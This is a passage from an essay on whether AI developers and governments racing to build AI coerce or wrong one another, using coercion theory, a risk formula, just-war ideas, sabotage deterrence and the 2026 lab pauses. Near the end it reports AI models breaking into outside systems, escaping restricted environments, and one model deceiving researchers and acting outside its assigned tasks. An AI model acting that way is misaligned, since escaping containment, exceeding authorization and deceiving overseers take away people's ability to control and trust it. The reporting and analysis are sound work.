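The safety motive matters most in the conditional announcement case. If B signs the licence because it fears an accident, and the training run would impose an unjustified risk, then the risk of catastrophe makes A's threat to carry out the run wrongful, even though the run is lawful. Whether A has coerced B then depends only on the choice prong. But this threat gets A a dataset and does not make B train anything. To claim that A forces it to race, B needs a theory under which A can coerce it without demanding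 anything.

### Coercion without a demand

Bazargan describes a case called SHIELD, in which a villain wants to kill an enemy and knows that you will shoot her if she tries. She grabs three children and holds them in front of her, so that you cannot stop her without shooting through them. In a second case, ALLEY, the villain stands on a roof above a dead end and cannot get a clear shot at her enemy. She throws a bomb towards thirty schoolchildren who have wandered into the alley. She expects a passer-by to pick it up and throw it towards the enemy, the only direction that will save the children.

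The villain demands nothing in either case, and once she has thrown the bomb in ALLEY, what she does no longer depends on the passer-by. Bazargan still counts both as *moral coercion*. On his definition, one person morally coerces another if she intentionally makes him choose between two harms, each to a different third party. She must do this to get him to choose the lesser harm, knowing that he will see a moral reason to choose it. Choosing a harm can mean causing it, enabling someone else to cause it, or letting it happen. Bazargan doesn't insist on the word "coercion" for cases without a conditional threat, but he thinks they share something important with ordinary threats.

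In each case, the victim's own aims are used against her. A blackmailer has no leverage over an adulterer who doesn't mind people knowing, and the villain in ALLEY can't use a passer-by who doesn't care about children. Bazargan calls this "hacking" a person's aims.

A's training run has much in common with the bomb. A asks B for nothing, and A's plans do not depend on what B does. By going ahead, A also removes the option in which nobody faces any risk. If B cares about safety, the pressure on it comes from its own conscience, which may lead it to build the kind of system it wishes nobody would build.

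The villain in Bazargan's case throws the bomb so that the passer-by will throw it on. A has no such aim, since it would train its model even if B did not exist. A is more like a builder who finds an old artillery shell on a roof, leaves it there because removing it would cost money, and lets it roll off into the alley. The passer-by below faces the same terrible choice, and the builder is to blame for the danger, but he has not coerced her because he was not trying to get her to do anything.

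A could have the required intention in unusual circumstances. Suppose A also sells chips, and trains a dangerous model so that a conscientious B will feel bound to buy A's chips to build defences against the model. That would come close to ALLEY, but nothing that developers have said about their rivals suggests that any of them has such a plan.

The two harms must also fall on different people, but in an AI race they mostly fall on the same people. The passer-by in ALLEY saves the children by killing someone else. If B's run lowers the risk for everyone, B is more like a lifeguard who bruises a swimmer while pulling him out of the water, and B would hardly need coercion as an excuse. If B's run raises the risk, B has not chosen the lesser harm, and Bazargan's definition no longer applies.

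Even if B met the whole definition, this would help it less than it might hope. Bazargan imagines a second version of ALLEY in which the bomb is left over from a war and falls off the roof by chance. The passer-by sees and does the same things in both versions. Bazargan thinks it would be odd to hold her less responsible in the first version merely because there was a villain on the roof. Her responsibility is reduced in both versions because she had so few options and did not want the man dead. In the first version, someone also wronged her by limiting those options, but this does not reduce her responsibility further.

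The passer-by's victim did nothing to lose his right not to be killed. He may therefore defend himself against her, and his estate may have a claim to compensation, even if she was morally required to throw the bomb. Bazargan adds that the victim should turn first to the villain, who is more responsible, and that the passer-by is liable only if the villain is out of reach. Similarly, people harmed by B's model could have a claim against B even if B was right to train it. But they could hardly turn to A first, as the victim in ALLEY can turn to the villain, because A never wanted the accident and B chose its own safeguards.

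According to Bazargan, someone under moral coercion may also refuse to give in when refusing makes things only slightly worse, because she need not let another person use her. If B is coerced, it could then stay out of the race without doing wrong, unless its run would lower the risk considerably.

Moral coercion also works only on people who weigh outcomes. Someone who believes she must never kill an innocent person will not throw the bomb towards one, whatever happens to the children. Similarly, nobody could morally coerce a developer into scaling if it believed that no one may ever expose the public to a risk of extinction. A safety-motivated B that races must think such a risk is sometimes justified, and A can argue that the risk from its own run is justified.

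### If A's run is wrong, so is B's

B's matching run exposes the same people to the same kind of danger, also without their consent. If exposing them without consent makes A's run wrongful, it seems to make B's wrongful too. Saying that A started the race doesn't help B, since A was probably responding to someone else's model, perhaps B's last one.

B might compare its run to self-defence, but the two differ because the run endangers the public, who have not attacked anyone. A woman who shoots a man to stop him from killing her does what he was trying to do, yet she does not wrong him, because he lost his right not to be shot when he attacked her.

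The objection also weakens B's complaint against A. A could not use Hansson's point about reciprocity to answer the nurse in Lagos, but the point does apply between two developers. If both train models that endanger everyone, they are like two drivers on the same road, and neither is well placed to complain about the other. B has a partial answer if it has long offered to stop when A does. It can say that it never accepted this exchange of risks and is only making the best of it. People outside both companies keep their full complaint against each.

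### When B's run could lower the total risk

B can still deny that the two runs are alike by arguing that A's makes a catastrophe more likely while B's makes one less likely. Pachocki makes a similar argument. The strongest reason he sees to keep training much smarter models quickly is the need to build defences against other AI. Models are becoming superhuman at breaking into computer systems, and he thinks there is a narrow window in which to use the best ones to secure critical infrastructure. He also warns that this must not become "an excuse for recklessness".

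A little algebra shows how much B has to prove. Let *p* be the chance that A's run causes a catastrophe if B stays out, and *r* the chance that it does so if B trains a model too. Let *q* be the chance that B's run causes a catastrophe when A's does not. Without B, the total risk is *p*. With B, it is *r* + (1 − *r*)*q*. B therefore lowers the total only if

*q* < (*p* − *r*) / (1 − *r*).

Under the formula, being more careful than A is not enough for B to reduce the overall risk, although developers often suggest that it is better for a careful firm to be at the frontier than a careless one. If B's run does nothing to make A's less dangerous, *r* is no smaller than *p*, and B can only add to the risk, however good its safeguards are. Suppose A's run alone carries a 10% risk. If B's presence lowers that to 9%, B's own run must carry a risk below about 1.1% for the overall risk to fall. If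 B's presence lowers it to 4%, B's own run can carry a risk of up to 6.25%.

B could reduce the risk from A's run in several ways. B's defences might stop A's model from doing damage. A might adopt safety methods that B develops. Pachocki observes that the concrete advances in alignment and monitoring so far have been closely tied to general progress in AI. Or B might win so many customers that A cancels its run.

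Competition can also have the opposite effect if A responds to B by cutting its tests short. Rendall and colleagues, writing mainly about the United States and China, warn that trying to reach artificial general intelligence first could start a race to the bottom on safety. The experts consulted by Saeri and colleagues gave a 16.6% chance that competition between developers or states would itself lead to a catastrophe within five years. That estimate is about racing in general, and a particular B might be an exception. But B would need evidence that it is one, and its good intentions are not evidence of how A will react.

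The value of *p* is also uncertain, because it depends on whether A would go ahead if B held back. OpenAI and Anthropic both paused some training in 2026, so B should not treat a competitor's next run as inevitable. B also has to show that less risky means, such as publishing its safety research or building purely defensive tools, could not reduce the danger as much.

Each firm is likely to think this argument applies to itself. Both could be right that their own run lowers the overall risk, though they can't both be the safer firm. If either run alone carries a 10% risk, and each firm's defences cut the risk from the other's run to 4%, then the two runs together carry a risk of at most 8%.

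| Who trains a model | Chance that one of these runs causes a catastrophe |
|---|---|
| Neither firm | 0% |
| A alone | 10% |
| B alone | 10% |
| Both firms | about 8% |

If A is going ahead, B's run makes the world safer, and the same is true of A's run if B is going ahead. Yet together they expose everyone to a risk of about 8% that would not exist if both had stayed out. B's argument works only while A is going ahead, because if A stops and B continues, B raises the risk from zero to 10%.

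## When a state's AI programme is a wrongful threat to another state

Governments make the same argument about each other as developers do, but a state has more to lose by falling behind than a developer, which may lose its customers. The state may fear that its rival will one day disable its defences or dictate who governs it. The question is whether a lawful programme that gives another state reason for such fears also wrongs that state.

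### What the United States and China say about leading in AI

President Trump has proclaimed "WHOEVER WINS AI, WINS!" and insists the United States will stay ahead of China, Rendall and colleagues report. In 2024 a congressional commission recommended a Manhattan Project-style programme to build artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that matches the most competent people at nearly all mental work. By May 2026 a White House memo had accused Chinese entities of "industrial-scale" campaigns to steal American frontier AI, according to Axios' *Trump aims to defy gravity with Beijing friendship summit* (2026). In November Trump said he wanted only "older chips" sold to China and would accept selling none, according to KJZZ's *Trump touts meeting with Xi and Putin but offers few results* (2026).

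The two governments are also talking. In May, Trump and Xi Jinping agreed to build what the White House called "a constructive relationship of strategic stability" (*President Donald J. Trump Secures Historic Deals with China*, 2026). Their officials held a first dialogue on AI during trade talks in September, according to China's commerce ministry (Global Times, *China, US hold first dialogue on AI*, 2026). Days later, both governments announced further exchanges on AI's risks and benefits and a channel for reporting incidents (both announcements quoted in ChinaTechNews.com, *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI*, 2026). The White House called the exchanges the "Super Intelligence Dialogue", after Trump's preferred name for AI, while China's announcement used "AI".

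In September, Scott Bessent said that America could not pause because China would not. In November, he promised that the two countries would compare ways of testing advanced models before release. *US, China Launch New AI Dialogue* (2026), from the Russian state outlet Sputnik, quotes his speech. After Trump and Xi met again in Shenzhen on 19 November, Bessent said they had agreed that humans should always take part in military decisions that use AI, according to AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026). Trump also announced "joint guardrails" but gave no details. These announcements do not limit how capable a model either country may build.

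It is less clear that China is racing. Rendall and colleagues find that China does not obviously talk or behave, at least in public, as if it were trying to reach superintelligence first. They quote the researcher Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh, who thinks people associated with the United States have constructed almost the whole story of a Chinese race for lasting dominance. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum (2025), in *Against racing to AGI*, add that governments were investing relatively little in frontier systems and that researchers still moved between countries. Rendall and colleagues also doubt that Washington has raced consistently, since it repeatedly loosened its controls on chip exports. Trump's remarks in November weaken that evidence. *US, China plan AI incident channel*, from the American state broadcaster VOA, describes both countries as racing to dominate.

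### What one state owes another

In *Nicaragua v. United States* (1986), the International Court of Justice held that international law caps a state's armaments only where that state has accepted a limit, by treaty or otherwise. A government may therefore build the most capable AI it can, even for its army, unless it has agreed not to.

The usual moral baseline here is a state's claim to security and self-government. The United Nations Charter forbids threatening or using force against any state's "territorial integrity or political independence". In *Just and Unjust Wars* (1977), the American philosopher Michael Walzer derives such claims from the rights of a country's people to be safe and to shape their common life without foreigners imposing a different one. Mill's defence of competition does not help to set this baseline, because people do not choose which state will dominate them as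 customers choose a seller.

On this baseline, a state has no claim to its rank. Neither China nor the United States loses anything the other owes it by being behind in AI, but either would lose something it is entitled to if the other disabled its power grid or chose its government.

In *The Metaphysics of Morals* (1797), Immanuel Kant wrote that where states have no common authority over them, a menacing increase in one state's power wrongs a weaker state even before the stronger one has done anything. This view seriously challenges Walzer's baseline, because a state whose rival could switch off its defences at will would remain independent only as long as the rival allowed it.

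But if growth alone were a wrong, two states that grew at the same pace would wrong each other, and neither could shift the blame. Kant also held that states have a duty to leave their lawless condition by accepting common rules. A government that takes his side should therefore object more to any refusal by its rival to discuss limits on data centres than to the size of those centres, and it must be willing to accept limits itself.

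### Walzer's three marks

Walzer asked when a state may strike first. He rejected the old view that it may do so to preserve the balance of power, and also the view that it must wait until an attack is imminent. It may strike, he argued, when it faces a sufficient threat, which has three marks:

- a manifest intent to injure
- enough active preparation to make that intent a real danger
- a situation in which waiting, or doing anything other than fighting, greatly increases the risk.

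Walzer's main example is Israel's attack on Egypt in June 1967. Egypt had moved its army into Sinai and closed the Straits of Tiran to Israeli ships, and President Nasser had said that if war came, the aim would be to destroy Israel. Israel could not keep its reservists mobilized for long. Walzer judged the attack justified, although he doubted that Nasser meant to start the war himself.

Walzer uses "threat" to mean a danger, whereas theorists of coercion usually mean a proposal. A programme could bear all three marks even if its government demanded nothing. It would then wrong the rival, and on Nozick's later view it could make the rival's response involuntary, but most moralized accounts would not count it as coercion. Walzer also sets a strict standard because he is asking when a state may start killing people, and much less provocation would justify a state in spending more on its own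 defences.

A civilian programme falls well short of being a wrongful threat. Suppose a government pays for data centres and a national laboratory to develop medicines and automate factories. It has shown no intent to injure anyone and is not preparing to. Waiting may leave the rival worse off, but the other country is mostly gaining wealth in the meantime. However, a government can turn AI to military use more quickly than most civilian technology, since a model that finds software flaws for engineers to repair can also find them for an attacker. That gives the rival a good reason to ask for assurances.

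A military programme involves preparation, but Walzer denies that the build-up typical of an arms race is a threat unless it breaks a limit the states have formally or tacitly agreed to. The programme's purpose matters a good deal. An AI system that protects an army's own networks endangers nobody, but one that tracks a rival's missile submarines might let its owner destroy the weapons the rival would use to retaliate against a nuclear attack. Rendall and colleagues report that some analysts fear such a system, while the political scientist James Fearon argues that countermeasures would defeat it.

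The Shenzhen agreement may have created the kind of limit Walzer had in mind. Bessent's fuller account, in Rediff's *Humans Will Always Control AI In Military Situations* (2026), is that AI "should not be allowed to be autonomous for major military actions". If either government later deployed a system that could launch such actions by itself, its rival could fairly treat this as more than another step in an arms race.

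A declared aim of dominance does not by itself show intent to injure, because the word is ambiguous. A government may want its companies to have the best models and the most customers, which is largely the aim of the American AI Action Plan. It may also want the power to overrule other states. Only the second aim is an intent to injure, because it would take away other countries' self-government. Walzer discounts boasting, so officials' speeches would count for little without plans to match.

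In 2024 Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, published something closer to such a plan, urging the United States to race ahead and then oversee an international safety regime from a position of strength. Rendall and colleagues think he assumed that Washington could either intimidate Beijing into accepting the regime or disarm and overthrow the Chinese government without unacceptable losses. If an American government adopted a plan to do that, its intent would be clear, but Aschenbrenner was a private citizen.

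Waiting could become much more dangerous if AI systems began to improve their successors so quickly that a lead of a few months became decisive. Walzer's test might then be met too late, since a rival could hide its intentions until nobody could stop it. But if urgency could replace intent, any country that made fast enough progress would be open to attack. Emer de Vattel, an eighteenth-century jurist whom Walzer discusses, suggested that when a neighbour with a record of ambition is about to become much more powerful, other states may ask it for guarantees, and may use force only if it refuses. For AI, a government could ask to inspect its rival's largest data centres long before it had grounds to attack them.

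### Why capability says little about intent

The political scientist Alexander Wendt observed in 1995 that five hundred British nuclear weapons worried the United States less than five North Korean ones. The difference came from Americans' decades of experience of how each government behaved, not from what the weapons could do.

Observers have even less evidence by which to judge AI programmes. They can count missile silos from satellite images, but AI capabilities are hard to count and often misjudged, as Rendall and colleagues point out. A hospital and a cyberwarfare unit may use the same model. In what political scientists call a *security dilemma*, one state arms to protect itself, its rival takes this for preparation to attack and arms too, and the first state sees its fears confirmed. If China sped up its AI development in response to American talk of dominance, Washington could mistake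 a reaction to its own words for evidence of China's aims.

The International Court of Justice faced a similar problem in its 1996 advisory opinion on nuclear weapons. Some states had argued that merely possessing them was an unlawful threat to use force. The Court accepted that possession may justify inferring that a state is prepared to use them, but it held that a threat is unlawful only if the force envisaged would be unlawful. Haksar and Berman similarly think that a threat takes its wrongness from the threatened act.

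The possibility that a rival's intentions will change does not show that it has done anything wrong. Governments often cite this possibility as a reason to plan for what the rival could do, which is sensible for a defence ministry and may justify stockpiling spare equipment or hardening networks. Better evidence of intent would be which targets the rival trains its systems to attack, whether it refuses inspections that it expects others to accept, and what it has done to weaker neighbours.

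### When one state makes a demand

In March 1939 Hitler summoned the Czechoslovak president, Emil Hácha, to Berlin. German officials told Hácha that their aircraft would bomb Prague unless he signed away his country's independence, and he signed. This differed from Germany's years of rearmament because Germany now demanded a specific act and threatened, if Hácha refused, a harm that his country had every right to be spared.

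A government with advanced AI could make the same kind of threat by telling a rival to give up a disputed island or lose its power grid. Under the Vienna Convention on the Law of Treaties (1969), a treaty is void if a state obtained it by threatening force in violation of the UN Charter's principles. Like Wertheimer's test, that rule is moralized, because it applies only when the force would be wrongful.

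But the grid threat would coerce the rival only into giving up the island. Like firm A's demand for a dataset, it would not coerce the rival into building AI.

Chip exports are a more realistic means of pressure. Suppose Washington proposed to sell China its best chips only if China opened its data centres to inspectors. China has no right to American chips, so on the moral baseline this is an offer. If China had been receiving the chips and expected to keep receiving them, the same proposal would be a threat on the predictive baseline, like the dealer's threat to cut off the addict. An unconditional ban is not a proposal, however much it harms China's programme.

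### Deterrence by threatened sabotage

The clearest conditional threat proposed for AI is meant to stop states from racing. In *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025), Dan Hendrycks of the Center for AI Safety, former Google chief executive Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang, then head of the data company Scale AI, argue that no great power will let a rival build superintelligence undisturbed. A rival that lost control of it would endanger everyone, and a rival that kept control would gain power over everyone else. On this view, states will disable projects that threaten them, and each will hold back because it knows this. *Superintelligence Strategy* calls the resulting standoff Mutual Assured AI Malfunction (MAIM), after mutual assured destruction between nuclear powers. A state could begin with covert sabotage, move on to open cyberattacks, and bomb data centres only as a last resort.

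*AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* (2025) suggests that such a standoff may arise by default and cites precedents, including American and Israeli cyberattacks on Iran's nuclear programme. A state that sabotages a programme in secret uses force without making a proposal. To deter a rival, it has to let the rival know what it will attack and what it will leave alone.

Suppose state X tells state Y that it will sabotage Y's largest AI project unless Y stops it. This is plainly a proposal, so whether X coerces Y depends mainly on whether Y's project already wrongs X:

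| Y's project | X's threat on a moralized account |
|---|---|
| An ordinary civilian or military programme | Coercive if Y has no reasonable alternative, because Y has a right that X not attack its territory |
| A bid for dominance that bears Walzer's three marks | Not coercive if the sabotage would be proportionate defence |
| A run that imposes an unjustified risk of catastrophe on everyone | Probably not coercive if X runs no comparable project and sabotage would lower the risk |

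If Y is making a bid for dominance but demands nothing of X, most moralized theories imply that neither state coerces the other, because Y acts wrongly but makes no proposal, and what X threatens to do is not wrong. Many people will find it odd that X does not coerce Y by threatening to wreck its laboratories. The same oddity arises with just punishment, and a defender can again reply that X coerces Y with justification. White's account also favours X here, because X would sabotage the project to remove a danger and demands only that Y remove it. If X demanded a trade concession instead, it would be closer to a blackmailer.

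X loses much of this defence if it is building the same thing. If two states race in secret while threatening to sabotage each other, both are making wrongful threats, unless they have agreed that each may stop the other. Bombing a nuclear power's data centre, the last resort, could start a war that killed millions of people who had no part in either project, so it may be wrong even when Y's project is wrong too. Walzer thought nuclear deterrence was similar, since governments threaten something terrible in order never to do it, and he defended the threat only as a grim necessity.

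Critics have mostly attacked the proposal on practical grounds. Rendall and colleagues, drawing partly on a critique by Peter Wildeford and Oscar Delaney, find it hard to imagine China or the United States going to war with a nuclear-armed rival over "ostensibly harmless activity". They add that either country might still risk war, as the United States did in the Cuban missile crisis, if it expected its rival to gain a decisive advantage.

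Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum take the proposal seriously as a way to buy time, but raise several problems. Better algorithms and chips will eventually let developers do without huge data centres, so sabotage can delay progress but probably not stop it for good. If developers learn to keep out hackers and saboteurs, only missile strikes will be left to deter them. A government might then fire at a data centre because it wrongly believed a forbidden training run was under way. The arrangement also works only if every important government already believes its rivals would act. States might also train their AI systems to defeat an enemy, which could make those systems more inclined to seek power.

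Hendrycks and Adam Khoja replied to critics later in 2025 in *AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option*, arguing that deterrence is preferable to the alternatives despite its difficulties. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum partly agree, since an unrestrained race could also end in nuclear war. They cannot say whether deterrence or a race is more likely to end that way, but they are more confident that states should cooperate.

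### Whether racing protects a state

A state that falls behind mainly fears that its rival will gain a *decisive strategic advantage*, which the philosopher Nick Bostrom defines as enough superiority to achieve complete world domination. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum doubt that finishing first would be enough to give a state this advantage. A country with slightly better AI than its rival may not be able to dominate it, and military strength may still depend on large numbers of weapons. No leading developer can currently stop a determined foreign government from stealing its models, so a large lead would be hard to keep. Rapid self-improvement by AI systems could produce a large lead anyway, but it would also make the winner more likely to lose control of its systems.

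Racing has dangers even for the winner. Rendall and colleagues name three: a state may lose the race, start a war, or help to create AI that nobody controls. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum show how such considerations change a state's incentives by giving each outcome a score. They revise the scores as their argument proceeds:

| Stage of the argument | Neither state races | Only we race | Both race | Only the rival races |
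|---|---|---|---|---|
| The case for racing | 3 | 4 | 2 | 0 |
| After counting the added risks | 3 | 4 | 1 | 0 |
| After doubting a decisive advantage | 3 | 3 | 1 | 0 |
| After counting the gains from cooperation | 5 | 3 | 1 | 0 |

The top row is a prisoner's dilemma. Each state does better by racing, whatever the other does, yet both would be better off if neither raced. In the bottom row, each state does best by matching its rival's choice to race or hold back.

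Most of the argument rests on cooperation. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum say that racing stops being the dominant strategy in the third row, but this is true only of strict dominance. With those scores, racing is as good as holding back if the rival holds back, and better if the rival races, so a state that saw any chance of its rival racing would still race. Only the higher value of mutual restraint in the bottom row changes this. If *p* is the chance that the rival races, holding back is then worth 5(1 − *p*) and racing is worth 3(1 − *p*) + *p*, so holding back is better as long as *p* is below two-thirds. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum warn that only the order of the scores matters, so the exact threshold means little.

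On these scores, racing is also the better reply to a rival that is certain to race. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum do not endorse that conclusion, because human extinction might be much worse than domination by a rival. They also deny that any rival is certain to race. A state can make its rival less likely to race by agreeing to limits that both can verify, or by sharing safety methods. During the Cold War, the United States told the Soviet Union about devices that prevent the unauthorized use of nuclear weapons, because it was safer if Soviet weapons had them too.

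A government's own conduct therefore affects *p*. If the United States declares that it must win, China has more reason to think that the United States will race whatever China does, and so more reason to race too. An American official who then says that China leaves the United States no choice may be describing the pressure accurately, but the United States would have helped create that pressure and could not blame China for all of it.

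## Whether a pressured developer has a reasonable alternative

Even if a rival did threaten a developer wrongfully, the threat would be coercive on Wertheimer's theory only if it also met his choice prong, which requires that the developer have no reasonable alternative to giving in. Almost everyone who gives in to a threat could have refused, so this prong depends on whether the person was entitled to give in rather than accept the consequences of refusing.

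### When someone may give in

According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Wertheimer thinks that whether someone has a reasonable alternative is itself a moral judgment and depends on context. Someone threatened with a beating might fairly say she had "no choice" but to sign a contract, but not that she had no choice but to commit a murder. The two cases differ in who is harmed when she gives in. Signing mostly harms her, and if a court cancels the contract, the loss falls on the man who threatened her. The murder would harm someone who had no part in the dispute.

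Whether an alternative is reasonable therefore depends on more than how bad it is for firm B. We might expect B to accept bankruptcy to avoid endangering other people, but not to avoid signing a bad contract.

Judges in contract cases similarly accept financial pressure as a reason for giving in. In *Austin Instrument v. Loral* (1971), Loral was building radar sets for the US Navy and would have owed damages for late delivery. Austin, which supplied some of the parts, threatened to stop deliveries unless Loral paid more and gave it another order. Loral asked ten other manufacturers, found that none could deliver in time, and agreed to Austin's demands. New York's highest court held that Loral had acted under duress.

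Criminal law is much stricter. Under the Model Penal Code, a draft statute that many American states have partly adopted, duress excuses a crime only if someone used or threatened unlawful force against the defendant or another person, and a person of "reasonable firmness" could not have resisted. The prospect of losing a business is not enough. The Code also denies the excuse to anyone who recklessly entered a situation where such threats were likely. English judges do not allow duress as a defence to murder.

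In the conditional announcement case, B's licence resembles Loral's agreement. If A's run would bankrupt B and only signing the licence would prevent that, B may well be entitled to sign, and signing may also make the public safer. B could lawfully train a dangerous model of its own instead, but that is morally closer to the crimes the Code deals with, because outsiders bear the consequences. Even a one-in-a-thousand chance of killing everyone would be a large risk to impose on the world to keep one company solvent. B would need no excuse if its run lowered the total risk, but few developers could show that theirs does.

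The Code's exception for recklessness also has a counterpart here. If B borrowed heavily for data centres that it can pay for only by building ever-larger models, it made slowing down more expensive. Its founders might answer that they entered the race because they expected less careful firms to win otherwise. That makes their decision to enter less reckless, but the debts are still not a good reason to endanger anyone.

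### What firm B could do instead

A demands nothing in the plain scaling case, so "giving in" can only mean that B trains a comparable model as fast as it can. B has at least five other options and can combine several of them.

B could slow down and finish its safety work before each training run and each release. It would still earn income from its existing models, but A's newer model would attract some of B's customers and researchers. How much this would hurt B depends heavily on how long it delays. When the leading firms are only a few months apart, a three-week delay is a nuisance, but a year's delay could leave B a generation behind.

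B could also specialise, for example by selling software to hospitals or engineering firms that care more about reliability than having the newest general model. These markets are smaller, and A may eventually take them if its general model can do the same work well enough. B would also lose much of its influence over how the most capable systems are built, which matters most to a firm that entered the race for safety reasons.

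Asking for regulation is easy, but it may take years and may fail, and B still has to decide what to do in the meantime. B's request also has to be sincere. Axios quotes Alex Bores, a New York legislator, who says technology companies have a long history of saying one thing while their lobbyists do the opposite. He pointed to OpenAI's efforts to weaken or defeat proposals for compulsory outside audits in several states. OpenAI says it is working on safeguards that governments do not yet require. Audits would have made it harder for a competitor to skimp on precautions, though they would not have capped anyone's training runs. A firm that helps to defeat a rule binding its competitors can't then cite the lack of that rule as proof that it had no alternative.

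A fourth possibility is a joint slowdown. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) distinguishes pacing within one company, which can decide on its own to put safety before speed, from pacing across the field, which needs both industry and government. Anthropic wants a "lawful, verifiable, effective mechanism" for field-wide pacing as soon as possible. Competition law makes private agreements to limit output risky, and B might have to admit inspectors and trust that competitors were not cheating. But B could publicly offer to slow down if others do, and it would lose almost nothing if they refused. Loral asked ten manufacturers before it gave in, and a developer who says it has no alternative should at least have made that offer.

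B would lose the most by leaving the frontier. Its investors would lose much of what they paid for, and some of its staff and chips might go to A. The public might lose too if B was more careful than the firms that remained. B could still build products on other firms' models or rent out its computers. Leaving may be close to the worst outcome for a company, but we expect a factory to close if it can't afford to treat its waste.

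### The pauses of 2026

OpenAI and Anthropic both slowed some of their work in 2026, which gives some evidence of what a developer loses by taking the first option. After OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face in July, and early tests suggested that its coming Astra model might be critically dangerous in cyberattacks, the company paused some reinforcement learning, the stage of training in which a model learns from rewards for doing tasks well. According to OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026), the pause lasted two weeks and covered the latest models intended for release. OpenAI also put its largest planned reinforcement learning run on hold until 28 August, and on 1 September it was still holding back some smaller experimental runs.

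OpenAI says its tighter security caused "great cost and delays to frontier research" but gives no amount. Gangwar (2026) reports in *OpenAI cancels GPT-6.1 Astra because it lied, cheated, and accessed apps* that OpenAI still released Astra in early September and two more GPT-6 models later that month.

A second pause began on 20 September, after a research model used a configuration error to gain limited access to the internet. OpenAI had teams of AI agents try to break out of its restricted environments, and they found several ways out. According to Asianet Newsable's *OpenAI Resumes Advanced AI Training Following Security Strengthenings*, the company repaired the flaws and resumed training on 1 October, after an 11-day pause. The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026) reports that OpenAI announced this only on 23 October, by which time it had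 barred the models from the internet. The day before the announcement, the safety evaluators METR and Redwood Research had described further weaknesses from a pilot review earlier in the year. They said they had not verified OpenAI's repairs, so outsiders could not yet tell whether the repairs were enough.

During the second pause OpenAI also dropped its plan to release GPT-6.1 Astra in October. Gangwar, relying on the Wall Street Journal, says the model had tried to deceive OpenAI's researchers and acted outside its assigned tasks. OpenAI said more mildly that the model was not good enough at "staying within scope and authorization" (quoted in Bloomberg's *OpenAI Unveils New Astra AI Model After Scrapping Prior Release*, 2026). It released a successor, GPT-6.2 Astra, on 17 November, so customers waited two to seven weeks longer than planned for a new version.

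There is little sign that the delays did OpenAI lasting commercial harm. It claimed that GPT-6.2 Astra beat Anthropic's most powerful Fable model on a test of professional work, at a fraction of the cost. Bloomberg reports that OpenAI was raising money at a valuation of $1.25 trillion. OpenAI had put off its stock market listing until 2027, but Bloomberg does not attribute this to the pauses. Nobody outside the company knows how many customers it would have won with an October release.

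Anthropic paused its higher-risk reinforcement learning environments, the simulated settings in which models practise tasks, for several weeks that summer after its models gained unauthorized access to real computer systems during tests. It wrote on 31 August that it had resumed most of this training, though some environments still needed manual review or a better monitor. In April, before those incidents came to light, it froze all changes to its production environments for about a month. It also moved roughly 150 product engineers to security, reliability and privacy work, and its product teams stopped developing most new features. In mid-November it was days away from its stock market listing.

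"We can't pause" is literally false of these companies, since both paused some of their most important training and remained among the leaders. This does not show that they could have stopped for a year. The pauses were partial, and both firms kept selling models and doing other research. They also slowed at around the same time, so neither lost much ground to the other. Meta did not join them, judging by PYMNTS's *OpenAI Slams the Brakes as Meta Floors the Gas*, and it might have caught up over a longer period. Customers are also much less likely to wait a year for a better model than three weeks.

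Stopping was also partly in the companies' own interest. A developer whose agents break into other firms' computers may face lawsuits and lose business customers, so continuing unchanged might have cost more than a short pause. That incentive is weaker when the danger is a remote catastrophe that has not yet damaged any developer's reputation.

The pauses are even less informative about weaker firms. A developer with one ageing model and six months of cash can't count on investors to forgive a missed release, so it can claim more plausibly than OpenAI that slowing down would ruin it. But even if the risk of ruin entitles it to sign a bad contract, that risk might not entitle it to release a model that it thinks could kill people.

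### An experiment on keeping up with a competitor

Fernández Domingos and Han (2026), in *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment*, tested how people respond when a competitor takes risks. They recruited participants online, matched them in pairs and analysed the choices of 338 people. Each participant played a company developing a technology and chose between Safe and Unsafe development in every round. Safe moved the company forward one step and Unsafe moved it one and a half. Unsafe also paid more immediately:

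| Participant's choice | Payoff if the opponent plays Safe | Payoff if the opponent plays Unsafe |
|---|---|---|
| Safe | 1 | 0.6 |
| Unsafe | 2.4 | 2 |

The race lasted at least five rounds. From then on it had a 20% chance of ending after each round, so races averaged nine rounds. Whoever had gone further won a prize of 100 units, and players who tied shared it. A winner or a tied player could then suffer a setback and lose everything earned in the race. The chance of a setback rose with the share of rounds in which that player had played Unsafe, up to 10%, 60% or 90%, depending on the group.

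Under these rules, a player who refuses to keep up can lose a great deal. Against an opponent who always plays Unsafe, a player who always plays Safe earns 0.6 units a round, or 5.4 over an average race, and never wins the prize. A player who also always plays Unsafe earns 18 units and half the prize. After allowing for the risk of a setback, her expected total is 61.2 units when the maximum risk is 10%, 27.2 when it is 60% and 6.8 when it is 90%.

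Fernández Domingos and Han registered two main predictions in advance, and the data supported neither. Participants played Unsafe about as often when the maximum risk was 90% as when it was 60%. Their general willingness to take risks, measured beforehand with a separate task, did not predict their choices either. The researchers later added the 10% group to test whether a lower maximum would produce a clearer difference.

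The results that gave the experiment its title come from unplanned analyses. Most clearly, participants tended to copy each other. Among those who were level with their opponent and had just played Safe, the odds of playing Unsafe were nearly twice as high if the opponent had just played Unsafe. The evidence about falling behind is weaker. When both players had just played Safe, the one who was ahead was less likely to switch to Unsafe, but this result was statistically significant in only one of the two fullest versions of the analysis (p = 0.048, against 0.113 in the other). Fernández Domingos and Han also warn that their figures describe associations and do not isolate the effect of one move on the next.

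Every group faced the same competition, so the experiment can't show how much unsafe behaviour competition itself causes. That would have required a comparison group developing the technology without a rival. The setback also hurt only the player who had taken the risk, so participants never had to decide whether to endanger other people to keep up, which is the decision that matters most for the choice prong.

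The game left out most of the alternatives that real developers have, since participants could not leave the race, specialise or agree to slow down. Two players who both chose Unsafe also earned twice as much per round as two who both chose Safe, whereas developers who fear a catastrophe say they would all be better off going slower. A company's board may also behave differently from people recruited on the internet. The copying makes it plausible that one firm's haste encourages another's, but people often copy a competitor when they could reasonably have done something else.

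### A model in which leaving does not protect you

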